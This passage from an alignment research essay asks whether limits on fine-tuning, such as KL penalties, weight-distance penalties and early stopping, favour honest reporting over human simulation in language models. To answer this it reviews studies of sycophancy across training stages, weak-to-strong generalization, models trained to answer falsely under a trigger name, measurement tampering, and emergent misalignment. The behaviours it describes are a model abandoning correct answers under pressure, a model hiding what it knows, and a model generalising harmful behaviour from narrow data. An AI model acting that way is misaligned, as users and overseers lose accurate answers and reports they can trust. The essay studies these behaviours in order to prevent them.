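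In 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's models and got a very different result, reported in the post *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*. The base model davinci gave the user's answer an average probability of 53.7%, where 50% would mean that the user's opinion had no effect. The newer davinci-002 gave it 53.5%, and an OpenAI researcher reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. Two fine-tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic.

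The discussion under the post did not settle the disagreement. Neither scoring the answers as Anthropic had done nor slightly changing the prompt made much difference. One commenter suspected that Anthropic's model with "zero steps" of reinforcement learning had already learned to write like a polite assistant, although some of the 2022 paper's wording suggests it was a raw pretrained model.

Even strong agreement would be weak evidence of human simulation, because the questions concern opinions and agreement does not necessarily conceal anything the model has learned. Another commenter pointed out that a pretrained model may also be imitating a website where people mostly agree with each other, or one where they mostly argue.

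Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, used factual questions instead. They tested 13 versions of open models, each with seven or eight billion weights, from raw pretrained models to the released assistants. Each multiple-choice question appeared once alone and once after a sentence that named a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B". From the model's probabilities they computed two quantities:

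lead = log p(own answer) − log p(named option), without the sentence

push = the amount by which the sentence reduces this lead

The model can switch to the named option only if the push is at least as large as the lead, so counting changed answers can be misleading. Suppose a pretrained model has a lead of 1 and the user's claim pushes it by 1.5. The model may well switch. If fine-tuning raises the lead to 8 and the push to 4, the model keeps its answer, even though the claim now affects it much more. In the experiment, post-training (all training after pretraining) multiplied the typical lead by two to twenty, while accuracy mostly changed by only a few points.

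Every raw model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim influenced it more than a claim from a stranger described as nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each pairing of model family and dataset, and the difference went in the same direction in the raw and released versions in 196 of 200 cases. Pretraining therefore teaches a model to consider who is speaking, which a human simulator would need to do.

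But an honest reasoner would also trust a professor more than an unreliable stranger. Much of the effect came from mentioning the option rather than from trust, because the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim. In the raw models, the professor's claim raised the log-odds of the named option by only about one unit more than that sentence did, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

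### What reward models learn from ambiguous examples

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, studied which rule a model learns when several fit its training examples. They used low-rank adapters to train LLaMA-30B, a raw pretrained model, as a reward model that picks the better of two replies to an instruction. In ordinary examples, the reply that follows the instruction is usually also the one a helpful person on the internet would write. They tested generalisation across 69 pairings of training and test sets, some designed to separate these two rules. A reward model that judges whether a reply follows the instruction corresponds to the direct translator, and one that favours what a typical person would write corresponds to the human simulator.

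The reward models did well when the test data only looked different from the training data. For example, models trained on Python problems were 84% accurate on questions about US history. The models did much worse on the tests that separated the two rules. After training on ordinary instructions, they preferred replies that broke an instruction if the prompt offered $100 for breaking it, and they favoured common human misconceptions.

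The reward model's mistakes resembled those of a simple rule that always picks the reply with the higher probability under the pretrained model. The reward model matched this rule on 70% of the test examples and the correct labels on only 66%. This is surprising because a reward model starts with a random final layer and has no built-in preference for likely text. Reversing all the training labels would have reversed its preferences.

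One possible explanation is that the model learned to use likelihood as a cue because likely replies tended to be correct in the training data. If so, reward models should have shared more mistakes with the rule when the cue was more reliable in training, but the correlation was only 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning picks up features that are common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable persona, though they consider their evidence for this weak.

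These results support the pessimistic view, but they also suggest that the human-like rule may have only a small head start. In one sycophancy test, replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with examples from the test data completely changed how the model generalised. If the wrong rule gave each of those six labels a probability of 1 in 100, they would amount to about 40 bits of evidence against it under an ideal code, compared with the 9,000-bit head start in Christiano's illustration. This comparison is rough because gradient descent is not an ideal code. Other shortcuts were also harder to remove. Models that had learned to prefer short replies still did so when 10% of the examples contradicted that preference.

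Clymer and colleagues also compared methods that change the model by different amounts. They used 15 difficult pairings and the score

(S − Z) / T

where S is the accuracy on the test data after training on the original data, Z is the accuracy of the rule that picks the likelier reply, and T is the accuracy the model can reach if it trains on similar test data. The highest attainable score was about 48%. Low-rank adapters scored 4%. Mass mean shift, which leaves the weights alone and looks for a direction in the model's activations that separates good replies from bad ones, scored 12%. Prompt tuning also leaves the weights alone, and trains only some extra input vectors, but it scored −1%.

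So changing the model less did not reliably make it generalise better. Even mass mean shift did about as well as guessing, or worse, on six of the 15 pairings. A model could also do well on every task by imitating good human judgement, so a high score would not have ruled out that the model was simulating competent people.

### Copying a weaker supervisor

The experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* are closer to the ELK problem, because a weak model plays the fallible labeller. The OpenAI team trained a small model on correct labels, let it label new questions, and fine-tuned a much stronger pretrained model on the results. A strong model that gives the right answer where its supervisor was wrong behaves like a direct translator, and one that repeats the supervisor's errors behaves like a human simulator. The team measured the result as

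gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is what the strong model achieves after training on correct labels. A perfect copy of the supervisor scores zero.

With ordinary fine-tuning, the result depended heavily on the task. On 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it when trained by the smallest supervisors, and some did worse than the same pretrained model without fine-tuning. Students recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred.

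This last result is some evidence against the pessimistic view, because the correct answer in that task is itself a human judgement. If pretraining had produced a good predictor of what raters prefer, one might expect even poor labels to elicit it. But choosing between two replies may require a different ability from predicting what people write.

The effect of early stopping is the best evidence here for the optimistic view. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it was learning the pattern in the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorising individual labels. It learned to answer correctly before it learned to copy the mistakes, as one would expect if answering correctly were the smaller change.

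Stopping training at the best point increased the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on the chatbot preferences. But finding that point requires correct labels, which a developer would not have for the questions that matter. Choosing the stopping point by the supervisor's labels was about 10 points worse on the language tasks, a gain of only about 5. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives theoretical bounds on the strong model's error and likewise concludes that developers should avoid training too long on weak labels.

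The OpenAI team tried other ways to limit change, including stronger weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and low-rank adapters of various sizes, and found no significant improvement from any of them. The team did not tune these methods carefully, and noted that such limits could matter more when the student can easily copy its supervisor. The methods listed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* include neither a KL penalty nor a penalty on distance from the starting weights.

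The strictest limit on changing the weights is to leave them as they are. The team gave models a prompt with five examples labelled by the weak supervisor, and the largest models did about as well as after fine-tuning, or better. The knowledge needed for those tasks was evidently easy to bring out. The team suspected that the pretraining text had contained many similar questions, which would make prompting look better than it would on unfamiliar ones.

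A different addition to training helped much more on the language tasks. It rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels:

L = (1 − α)·CE(f, f_weak) + α·CE(f, f̂)

CE is the cross-entropy, which measures how poorly one set of probabilities matches another. The student's prediction is f, the supervisor's label is f_weak, and f̂ is f rounded to yes or no. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this loss raised the median recovered share of the gap from about 25% to nearly 80%.

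The confidence term relies on the student's existing predictions, but it does not keep the student close to the reference model. If the reference model gives the right answer a probability of 60%, a KL penalty pulls the student's probability towards 60%, while the confidence term can push it towards 100%. A method can therefore use information in a pretrained model without limiting how far the student's outputs move from that model's.

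### When copying is easy

The students' advantage over their supervisors depended on how hard the supervisors' mistakes were to predict. One experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* added a sentence to each prompt that gave the supervisor's label, such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?", so the student only had to repeat a word to copy the supervisor. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence term, it fell from about 80% to about 5%.

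The team also made sets of labels with the same number of errors in different places. The student often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but it soon learned to copy them when they were all on the longest questions. So which behaviour is closer depends on how much the student would have to learn to reproduce the errors, not on the supervisor's accuracy alone.

Human raters probably fall between these cases. Their answers are not in the prompt, but pretraining makes it easier for a model to copy people than to copy a small model. For this reason, the team warned that its main results might be too optimistic.

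Another reason for caution is that pretraining text already contains many correct answers written by people, so a student could do well by imitating experts. An experiment with images avoids part of this problem. The student was built on DINO, a network that had learned from images without labels. Its training labels came from AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The researchers froze DINO and trained only a simple classifier on its internal features, much as ARC's reporter reads a predictor. The larger of two versions of the student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% for an identical classifier trained on correct labels, so it recovered about 42% of the gap between AlexNet and that classifier. DINO had never seen an expert's answers, although the categories were still human ones, such as kinds of animal.

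### Knowledge that survives false training

A model can learn to give wrong answers while still representing the correct ones. The OpenAI team trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to predict the correct labels on a set of language tasks. The probes were 72% accurate on the original pretrained models and 78% accurate on models fine-tuned on the weak supervisor's flawed labels, so the fine-tuning had made the correct answers easier to predict from the activations.

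In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues deliberately trained models to give both kinds of answer. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models. The training labels were correct for prompts with the name "Alice" and followed a plausible but wrong rule for prompts with "Bob", so the models make errors whenever "Bob" appears. For example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, and assumes that the largest city in a region is its capital. Alice corresponds to the direct translator and Bob to the human simulator.

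The researchers used low-rank adapters to keep the changes small. They then trained probes on easy questions from Alice and tested them on hard questions from Bob. The best type of probe recovered 75% of the gap between matching Bob's labels and matching the truth, but in the later layers the probes sometimes matched Bob's labels instead.

They also compared adapters with full fine-tuning on all but the largest model. The best type of probe recovered 76% of the gap with adapters and 69% with full fine-tuning. Averaged over all probing methods, the figures were 56% and 53%. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a smaller and a larger change, and it suggests that the smaller one leaves the truth slightly easier for probes to find, but not that it makes the model more likely to state the truth.

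Optimists can point out that the truth remained accessible, and pessimists that a small adapter was enough to make most of the models give false answers whenever they saw a particular name. Neither observation shows which behaviour training would produce by itself, because the labels specified both the true and the false answers. Two of the 12 false rules, including the one about capitals, were hard for the models to learn, so some false answers do seem to lie further from the pretrained model than others.

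Later work uses models that hide something more specific. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt, but they could recover it either from the model's internals or from its inputs and outputs alone. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second, honest persona inside the model instead of a separate decoder. This setup is closer to an assistant, because the persona that reports the model's knowledge shares the network that holds it.

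*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, describes the closest experimental version of the vault. They trained models to predict measurements that stand in for some outcome, as camera footage stands in for the diamond's presence. They then tested whether probes and fine-tuned models trained only on cases with accurate measurements could still predict the outcome when the measurements were wrong. Predicting the outcome corresponds to direct translation, and predicting the measurements corresponds to human simulation.

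A failure on these benchmarks is harder to interpret than one with the quirky models. Mallen and colleagues point out that Roger and colleagues did not train the true outcome into their models, so a model that gets it wrong may never have learned to track it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* recommends trying other methods of controlling generalisation on such cases. A KL penalty or a distance penalty would be a natural candidate, since a developer could vary its strength and see whether the model still tracks the outcome.

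### Raw models and assistants as starting points

A KL penalty often uses an existing assistant as its reference model, and the behaviour closest to that assistant may not be the one closest to the pretrained model. Yao and colleagues compared how pretrained models and released assistants responded when a user objected to their answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", giving no reason or alternative. At almost every confidence level, the pretrained models gave up no more than 20% of their correct answers, and they gave up hardly any of their high-confidence ones. The released assistants gave up more than half of their low-confidence correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones.

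In the Tülu-3 family, the tendency to give in to objections was strongest right after supervised fine-tuning, and later preference training reduced it, but in another family it grew at every stage. For objections of this kind, a pretrained model would be the more honest reference model. A KL penalty towards one of these assistants could help preserve its tendency to give in. The models were small by current standards and answered with a single letter, so assistants that reason before they answer might behave differently.

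In a much larger study, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 series of open models through 741 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. In most series, models abandoned a verdict under pressure even before post-training began. Post-training changed the average amount by a median of only 0.11, sometimes up and sometimes down.

Yao and colleagues had each model answer factual questions itself and counted how often it abandoned a correct answer. Huang and Cai used short moral stories and wrote the model's first verdict themselves, whether right or wrong. They then measured how much more often the model changed that verdict after an objection than after a neutral remark. A model may be less likely to abandon its own answer than one written for it.

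Raw models can also differ widely in how readily they agree with the user. Developers now often put examples of instructions and answers into the later stages of pretraining, so a "raw" model may already have learned from them. In OLMo-3 7B, an opposing opinion initially raised the probability of dropping the verdict by 0.24 compared with a neutral remark. Within 2,000 steps of such data entering training, this effect rose to 0.59. Instruction-style data cannot be the whole explanation, because Apertus v1 8B also had some in pretraining, yet the effect stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, when it rose from 0.10 to 0.27.

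Huang and Cai also examined which questions a model gives in on, and here post-training mattered much more. They measured how well an earlier checkpoint's responses to pressure predict those of the released model, beyond what its behaviour without pressure already predicts. A score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no additional information. For six released models, the raw model scored at most 0.15, while the checkpoint after preference training scored between 0.85 and 0.98. For five models that went from pretraining to reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning, the raw model scored between 0.33 and 0.94 on a similar measure.

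A released model tends to share its weak points with the checkpoint just before the last stage of training. One would expect this if the last stage changes relatively little, though the study did not test whether a KL penalty was responsible. Two assistants with the same average sycophancy can therefore be very different starting points for any particular question.

A developer can also change the starting point. Before training on the weak supervisor's preferences, the OpenAI team trained the strong model to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without showing it which replies people preferred. With this step, the share of the gap recovered rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Adding ideal early stopping brought the total to between 30% and 40%, compared with the original 10%.

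### How the question and the scale matter

In these results, which behaviour is closer to the pretrained model seems to depend on the question and the prompt. Correct answers seem closer on ordinary factual questions, where people have often written the right answer and the labeller's mistakes follow no simple pattern. The human answer seems closer when it is a common misconception, and copying is clearly closer when the expected answer is already in the prompt. In the earlier example, a difference of this kind in the reference model produced odds of 15 to 1 between two answers that earned equal reward.

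The effect of scale also depends on the kind of mistake. In the OpenAI experiments, larger students copied fewer of a weak model's errors. Clymer and colleagues found that the errors of larger reward models overlapped more with those of the rule that picks the likelier reply. Larger models also did no better on average on their tests of unwanted personas and misleading cues. One possible explanation is that pretraining at larger scale mainly improves a model's knowledge of what people write, which would make human mistakes easier to copy but not a small model's. That would be a problem for ELK, where the labellers are human, but nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the reward models only ranged from 3 to 30 billion weights.

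The starting model can matter more than both of these factors, because an objection that has little effect on a pretrained model can make its fine-tuned version abandon a correct answer. We have much less evidence about questions like the one in the vault, where the model knows something that no person has written down. The image experiment comes closest. In it, the smaller student recovered about 58% of the gap and the larger one about 42%.

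## Evidence on whether these constraints charge for size or speed

ARC designed its penalties to favour reporters that are short or fast. Limits on change could do the same in an assistant if a small change in weights or outputs usually adds a short or fast procedure to the model. Researchers count different things when they measure the size of fine-tuning updates, so their figures for learning to solve mathematics problems range from about 200 bits to more than a billion changed weights.

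### How large a fine-tuning update is

Fine-tuning can usually change every weight independently. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) tested how much of this freedom it needs by training only a few numbers, which a fixed random projection converted into changes to all the weights. With 200 such numbers, the language model RoBERTa reached 90% of its usual performance at recognising paraphrases. Larger models tended to need fewer.

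Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, got down to 13. They changed each weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions of the original matrix and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v, which many layers can share. Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 208 bits. With reinforcement learning, they were enough to raise Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an assistant with about seven billion weights, from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

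This 208-bit update is shorter than either update in Christiano's illustration, where the human simulator needed 1,000 bits on top of the pretrained model and the direct translator needed 10,000. But the 208 bits don't include the code that builds the projections, and the model was already an assistant that may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The update is also a real example of how squared distance can overstate description length, since thirteen numbers can change billions of weights.

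Supervised fine-tuning did much worse than reinforcement learning with so few numbers. It reached 83% with 13 and 84% with 120, compared with 95% for reinforcement learning with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that worked solutions contain a lot of detail irrelevant to getting the answer right, and that supervised training gives the model no way to separate it from the detail that matters. In reinforcement learning, all the useful information is in the score, which carries at most one bit per attempt if it only marks the answer right or wrong. Their GSM8K runs made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, so the scores contained at most 90,000 bits. If this explanation is correct, supervised training on answers that people wrote may also teach the model the writers' habits, which a human simulator could use.

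*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) counted how many weights differed between released models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, ignoring differences of up to 0.00001, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The most important factor was whether the training text resembled what the model would have written anyway. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7%.

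In otherwise matching runs, a KL penalty made almost no difference to the share of weights that stayed the same, which was 69.8% with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

Even an update that leaves most weights unchanged can have a long description. If 20% of seven billion weights change, specifying which ones takes about 0.72 bits per weight in the model, or five billion bits in total, not counting the new values. A shorter rule might pick out the same weights. Two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance, which is some evidence for such a rule. But within each weight matrix, the changes spanned nearly all the available directions, whereas a low-rank adapter confines them to a few.

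Rounding partly explains why so many weights look unchanged after reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% look unchanged after it. Networks usually compute with a 16-bit format in which a weight changes only if the update is larger than roughly 1/256 of its value. At a learning rate of 0.000003, Adam typically moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step, so any weight larger than about 0.0008 looks the same afterwards. A more precise copy of the weights keeps the small changes, which may show up in the 16-bit weights many steps later. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding only makes an existing pattern more visible, because reinforcement learning already tends to make its larger changes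 in particular places. Either way, the number of unchanged weights depends partly on how the computer stores them, so it is a poor measure of how complicated the new behaviour is.

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), adapters trained on only 100 problems matched the accuracy that models trained with reinforcement learning reached on two mathematics benchmarks. The adapters had 0.27% to 0.49% as many weights as the original model, which is at least 19 million for a model with seven billion weights. This figure and the earlier ones are upper bounds on the information an update needs, and the bounds for similar improvements in mathematics differ by a factor of millions.

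### Counting the bits a task needs

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure something very close to conditional description length. For a task T, a required score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, so researchers look for short programs, each of which gives an upper bound. Some of these programs contain a compressed prompt, some contain compressed training examples and code to fine-tune the model on them, and some contain adapter weights.

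The programs can be very short. One of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the pretrained model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, where the study's three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without a program. For English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from about 23 to 34. Reaching the highest scores could take much longer programs. SmolLM3, a smaller model, stopped improving on GSM8K only when the program was about six gigabytes long. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference, though the post-training data had included examples of the same tasks.

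This supports the optimists' assumption that pretraining builds most of a useful ability and a short addition can bring it out, but it does not show that fine-tuning finds the short addition. Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss a method that compresses the difference between a pretrained and a fine-tuned model to about one bit per weight. For SmolLM3 that would be three billion bits, but the whole GSM8K training set is only about 30 million bits, so a program that stores the data and repeats the fine-tuning is about a hundred times shorter. Ordinary training therefore produces weight changes that look very complicated even when a much shorter description exists.

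A researcher could use the same method on the two reporters by collecting questions with a popular wrong answer, then finding the shortest program that makes a pretrained model give the true answers and the shortest that makes it give the popular ones. Close lengths would be hard to interpret. If the shortest programs found took 5,000 bits for the true answers and 4,000 for the popular ones, a better search could still reverse the order. The method would also require questions whose answers the researcher knows, so it could not directly measure how long a program must be to make the model report information that it has and the researcher lacks.

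### Emergent misalignment: a broad rule and a narrow one

Seeing which of two behaviours training produces when both fit the data is more useful than knowing how many bits a behaviour needs. The closest experiments to this are on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Insecure code is the best-known example, but bad medical advice and risky financial advice have the same effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al.) mentions a survey of experts, taken before the discovery was published, which showed that it was highly unexpected.

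A model trained on bad medical advice could learn the narrow rule "give harmful answers about medicine" or the broad rule "give harmful answers". Both rules fit the data, just as an honest reporter and a human simulator both fit correct labels, but the researcher can easily tell which rule the model learned by asking it about something other than medicine.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the broad and narrow solutions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). Ordinary fine-tuning produced the broad solution. To get the narrow one, they had to add a KL penalty that kept the model's behaviour on prompts from other domains close to the original. They compared how well each solution fitted the data, how large a weight change it needed and how stable it was. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) report in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment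 in Language Models* that the broad solution needed a smaller weight change and was more stable. When the narrow solution was trained a little more without the penalty, the misalignment spread again.

Emergent misalignment is good evidence that limits on weight change can favour a rule without exceptions. It supports the claim that such limits would discourage a reporter that answers "banana" in 2022. But neither of the reporters in ELK needs such an exception, so this evidence does not show which of the two is closer to the pretrained model.

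Ordinary training reliably produces the broad rule rather than the narrow one, which also raises doubts about using weight distance as a measure of length. The narrow rule adds the condition "only when the question is about medicine", and a pretrained model surely already represents whether a question is about medicine, so the narrow rule should be only slightly longer in bits. Either conditions are harder to add to a network than to a sentence, or the size of a weight change reflects something other than length.

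Zhang and colleagues' attempts to find a better-behaved solution by varying the learning schedule, described earlier, support the same conclusion. They also found that in most cases broad misalignment grew roughly with the logarithm of the improvement in training loss, so models that learned the narrow task better usually behaved worse elsewhere. Even training on the most popular human answers to chemistry questions caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on the least popular answers.

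### How far the broad rule reaches

The broad solution is stronger on some prompts than on others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far 822 prompts from real conversations lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful replies. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the layer that worked best, so predictions for a single prompt would be less accurate.

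If fine-tuning had simply switched the model to an evil persona, distance should have mattered much less. Instructing a model to be evil gave an average correlation of only −0.08, with large differences between models. Li, Dai and colleagues also found that different datasets can produce misalignment in different ways. Researchers can often reduce misalignment by removing a particular direction from a model's activations. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction found in that model cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%.

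Rewriting the same content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the misalignment on average. If fine-tuning had only added something short like "be harmful" to the model, the format would not obviously matter. The results suggest a change that spreads from the training examples to similar ones and is weaker for less similar ones.

That would be a problem for the optimistic view if honesty spreads in the same way. Developers can teach honest answers only on questions people can check. If a scene with an unfamiliar kind of tampering produces very different activations in the model from those questions, honesty learned on them might have little effect there. This is a guess about honesty, because Li and colleagues studied harmful behaviour, and only under supervised fine-tuning.

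### Penalties as a defence

Kaczér and colleagues tested whether a developer could prevent emergent misalignment by limiting change. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 assistants on four harmful datasets, with either a KL penalty or a penalty on the squared distance between the original and fine-tuned models' internal activations. Both penalties applied to the training examples themselves and not to other domains. For the model with seven billion weights, the percentages of misaligned answers were:

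| Training data | Other subjects, no penalty | Other subjects, KL | Other subjects, activation distance | Same subject, no penalty | Same subject, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 26.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 24.4 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The KL penalty removed at least 90% of the misalignment on other subjects and 31% to 62% of it on the subject of the training data. The penalty may favour the narrow rule, or the model may have learned less, since broad misalignment tends to grow as the training loss falls. The activation penalty changed almost nothing, even on the training subject, so it may have been too weak to be a useful test. Each result comes from a single run.

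The tests on harmless tasks give better evidence about size. In one, the model had to simplify arithmetic expressions in which the operators had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Such a rule can be stated in one sentence. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped operators. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training. On questions about texts in Faroese, which the model had probably seen very little of, accuracy rose from zero to 44.6% with the penalty, slightly higher than the 41.6% without it.

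A KL penalty grows with how improbable the new answers are under the reference model, however simple the reason for giving them. The penalty kept the model from learning the operator rule, which is very short but makes confident answers wrong, and allowed it to learn a language task that seems to need much more new information. If the penalty measured the length of the added procedure, we would expect the operator rule to be the easier of the two to learn. A KL penalty would also discourage an honest answer that contradicts the reference model's confident prediction, even if learning to answer honestly took only a few bits of new information.

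The KL penalty interfered less with reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without the penalty and to 88% with it. Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results with a different method, mixing in 5% of ordinary instruction data and choosing examples to which a misaligned model assigns much lower probability than an aligned one does. This nearly eliminated misalignment on other subjects while still allowing the model to learn both the harmful task and the harmless ones. Choosing data that separates the two solutions worked better than limiting change in general, but it requires examples on which they differ, and people do not have such examples for ELK's hardest questions.

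A developer can also constrain specific features inside the model. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) identifies features that control the misaligned behaviour and discourages fine-tuning from strengthening them, which reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without harming performance on the main task. With prolonged training the misalignment came back, apparently through other features or layers. A penalty on one mechanism may therefore only delay the misalignment until training produces it through another.

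### Early stopping and the order of learning

If the broad solution needs the smaller weight change, a short training run should reach it first. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, often found that models learned the narrow task first. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and saved copies every few steps. Two models became broadly misaligned with both random seeds, and three more did with one seed. In these seven runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before their answers to other questions became measurably worse than those of a model trained on secure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had fully learned the task by step 8 of 40 and still showed no significant misalignment.

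Lowering the learning rate had a similar effect. With the rate at 3% of the default, GPT-4o kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task and lost 76.5% of its misalignment. By the rough formula 1/(ηt), this is like making a distance penalty 33 times stronger.

Training on bad medical advice gave a different result. All 12 models became broadly misaligned, and misalignment appeared when they had learned only about 39% of the task on average. Stopping early could not both prevent this and keep at least 90% of what the models had learned. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the result differed because their questions about harm and safety are much closer to medicine than to code. This explanation fits the finding that misalignment spreads to nearby prompts first.

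The results on honesty are more encouraging. Training on insecure code made models less truthful on TruthfulQA in 13 runs. In 11 of them, stopping early would have avoided this while keeping an average of 99% of the coding skill. In the other two, truthfulness declined before the model had learned much of the task. A checkpoint counted as safe if it was not significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart, so this test may have missed small declines.

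So the solution that is smallest at the end of training is not necessarily the one training reaches first. Differences in models and data may explain some of the conflict with Soligo and colleagues' findings, but research on weight decay shows that both findings can be true of the same network.

### Weight decay and efficient circuits

In grokking, a small network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, then, after much more training, suddenly gets the new ones right too. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain this as a competition between two circuits, or mechanisms inside the network that produce answers. A memorising circuit stores each example, and a generalising circuit works out the answer. The generalising circuit is slower to learn but more efficient, because it needs smaller weights to give equally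 confident answers. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, therefore eventually favours it, even when both circuits get every training example right.

A small example shows how this depends on the amount of data. Suppose that for a given level of confidence, the generalising circuit needs weights with a total square of 400, however many examples there are, and the memorising circuit needs 0.2 for each example. Weight decay adds α/2 times these amounts to the loss:

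| Training examples | Memorising circuit | Generalising circuit | Smaller penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 × α/2 | 400 × α/2 | Memorising |
| 2,000 | 400 × α/2 | 400 × α/2 | Equal |
| 5,000 | 1,000 × α/2 | 400 × α/2 | Generalising |

Doubling α doubles both penalties, so the two circuits still have equal penalties at 2,000 examples. Varma and colleagues confirmed this prediction on small networks that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic). They trained each network until it could answer every question, then continued training it on only part of the data. Below a certain number of examples, accuracy on the questions left out fell almost to zero, and this threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried.

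The explanation also shows how early stopping and weight decay can favour different circuits. In the simulation, each circuit's strength is a product of two weights, w = w₁w₂. At the start, w₁ is zero for both circuits, and w₂ is much smaller for the generalising one. The gradient on w₁ is proportional to w₂, and w₁ is then multiplied by w₂, so a circuit's strength initially grows in proportion to w₂². If w₂ is 1 for the memorising circuit and 0.01 for the generalising one, the memorising circuit initially grows about 10,000 times faster. The network therefore memorises first and generalises only if training runs long enough. Early stopping matches a distance penalty when the loss is bowl-shaped, but not here, because each circuit's strength is a product of two weights.

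An honest reporter may have to memorise something if the labels contain mistakes, even though neither of ELK's reporters is a memorising circuit. Suppose direct translation needs a squared norm of 300, human simulation needs 400, and fitting each mistaken label as an exception adds 5 to the translator's total. The totals are equal at 20 mistakes, or 2,000 labels if 1% are wrong. With more labels of the same quality, weight decay favours the human simulator, unless the translator leaves the mistakes unfitted, which raises its loss. If the labels were perfect, the translator would have the smaller norm however many there were. These numbers are invented, and human simulation could just as well be the one that starts with the smaller norm.

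This effect is probably weak when fine-tuning an assistant. Grokking takes a very long time, and some runs in the study spent millions of passes through the data at intermediate accuracy. In a typical fine-tuning run, weight decay shrinks the weights by only about 0.1%. It has much longer to act in pretraining, so it may influence which circuits the model has when fine-tuning begins. Varma and colleagues also point out that grokking can happen without weight decay, and that realistic networks contain many circuits of varying speed and efficiency, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

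Efficiency differs from both length and speed. A circuit with many small weights can have a lower norm than one with a few large weights, even if it takes far longer to describe.
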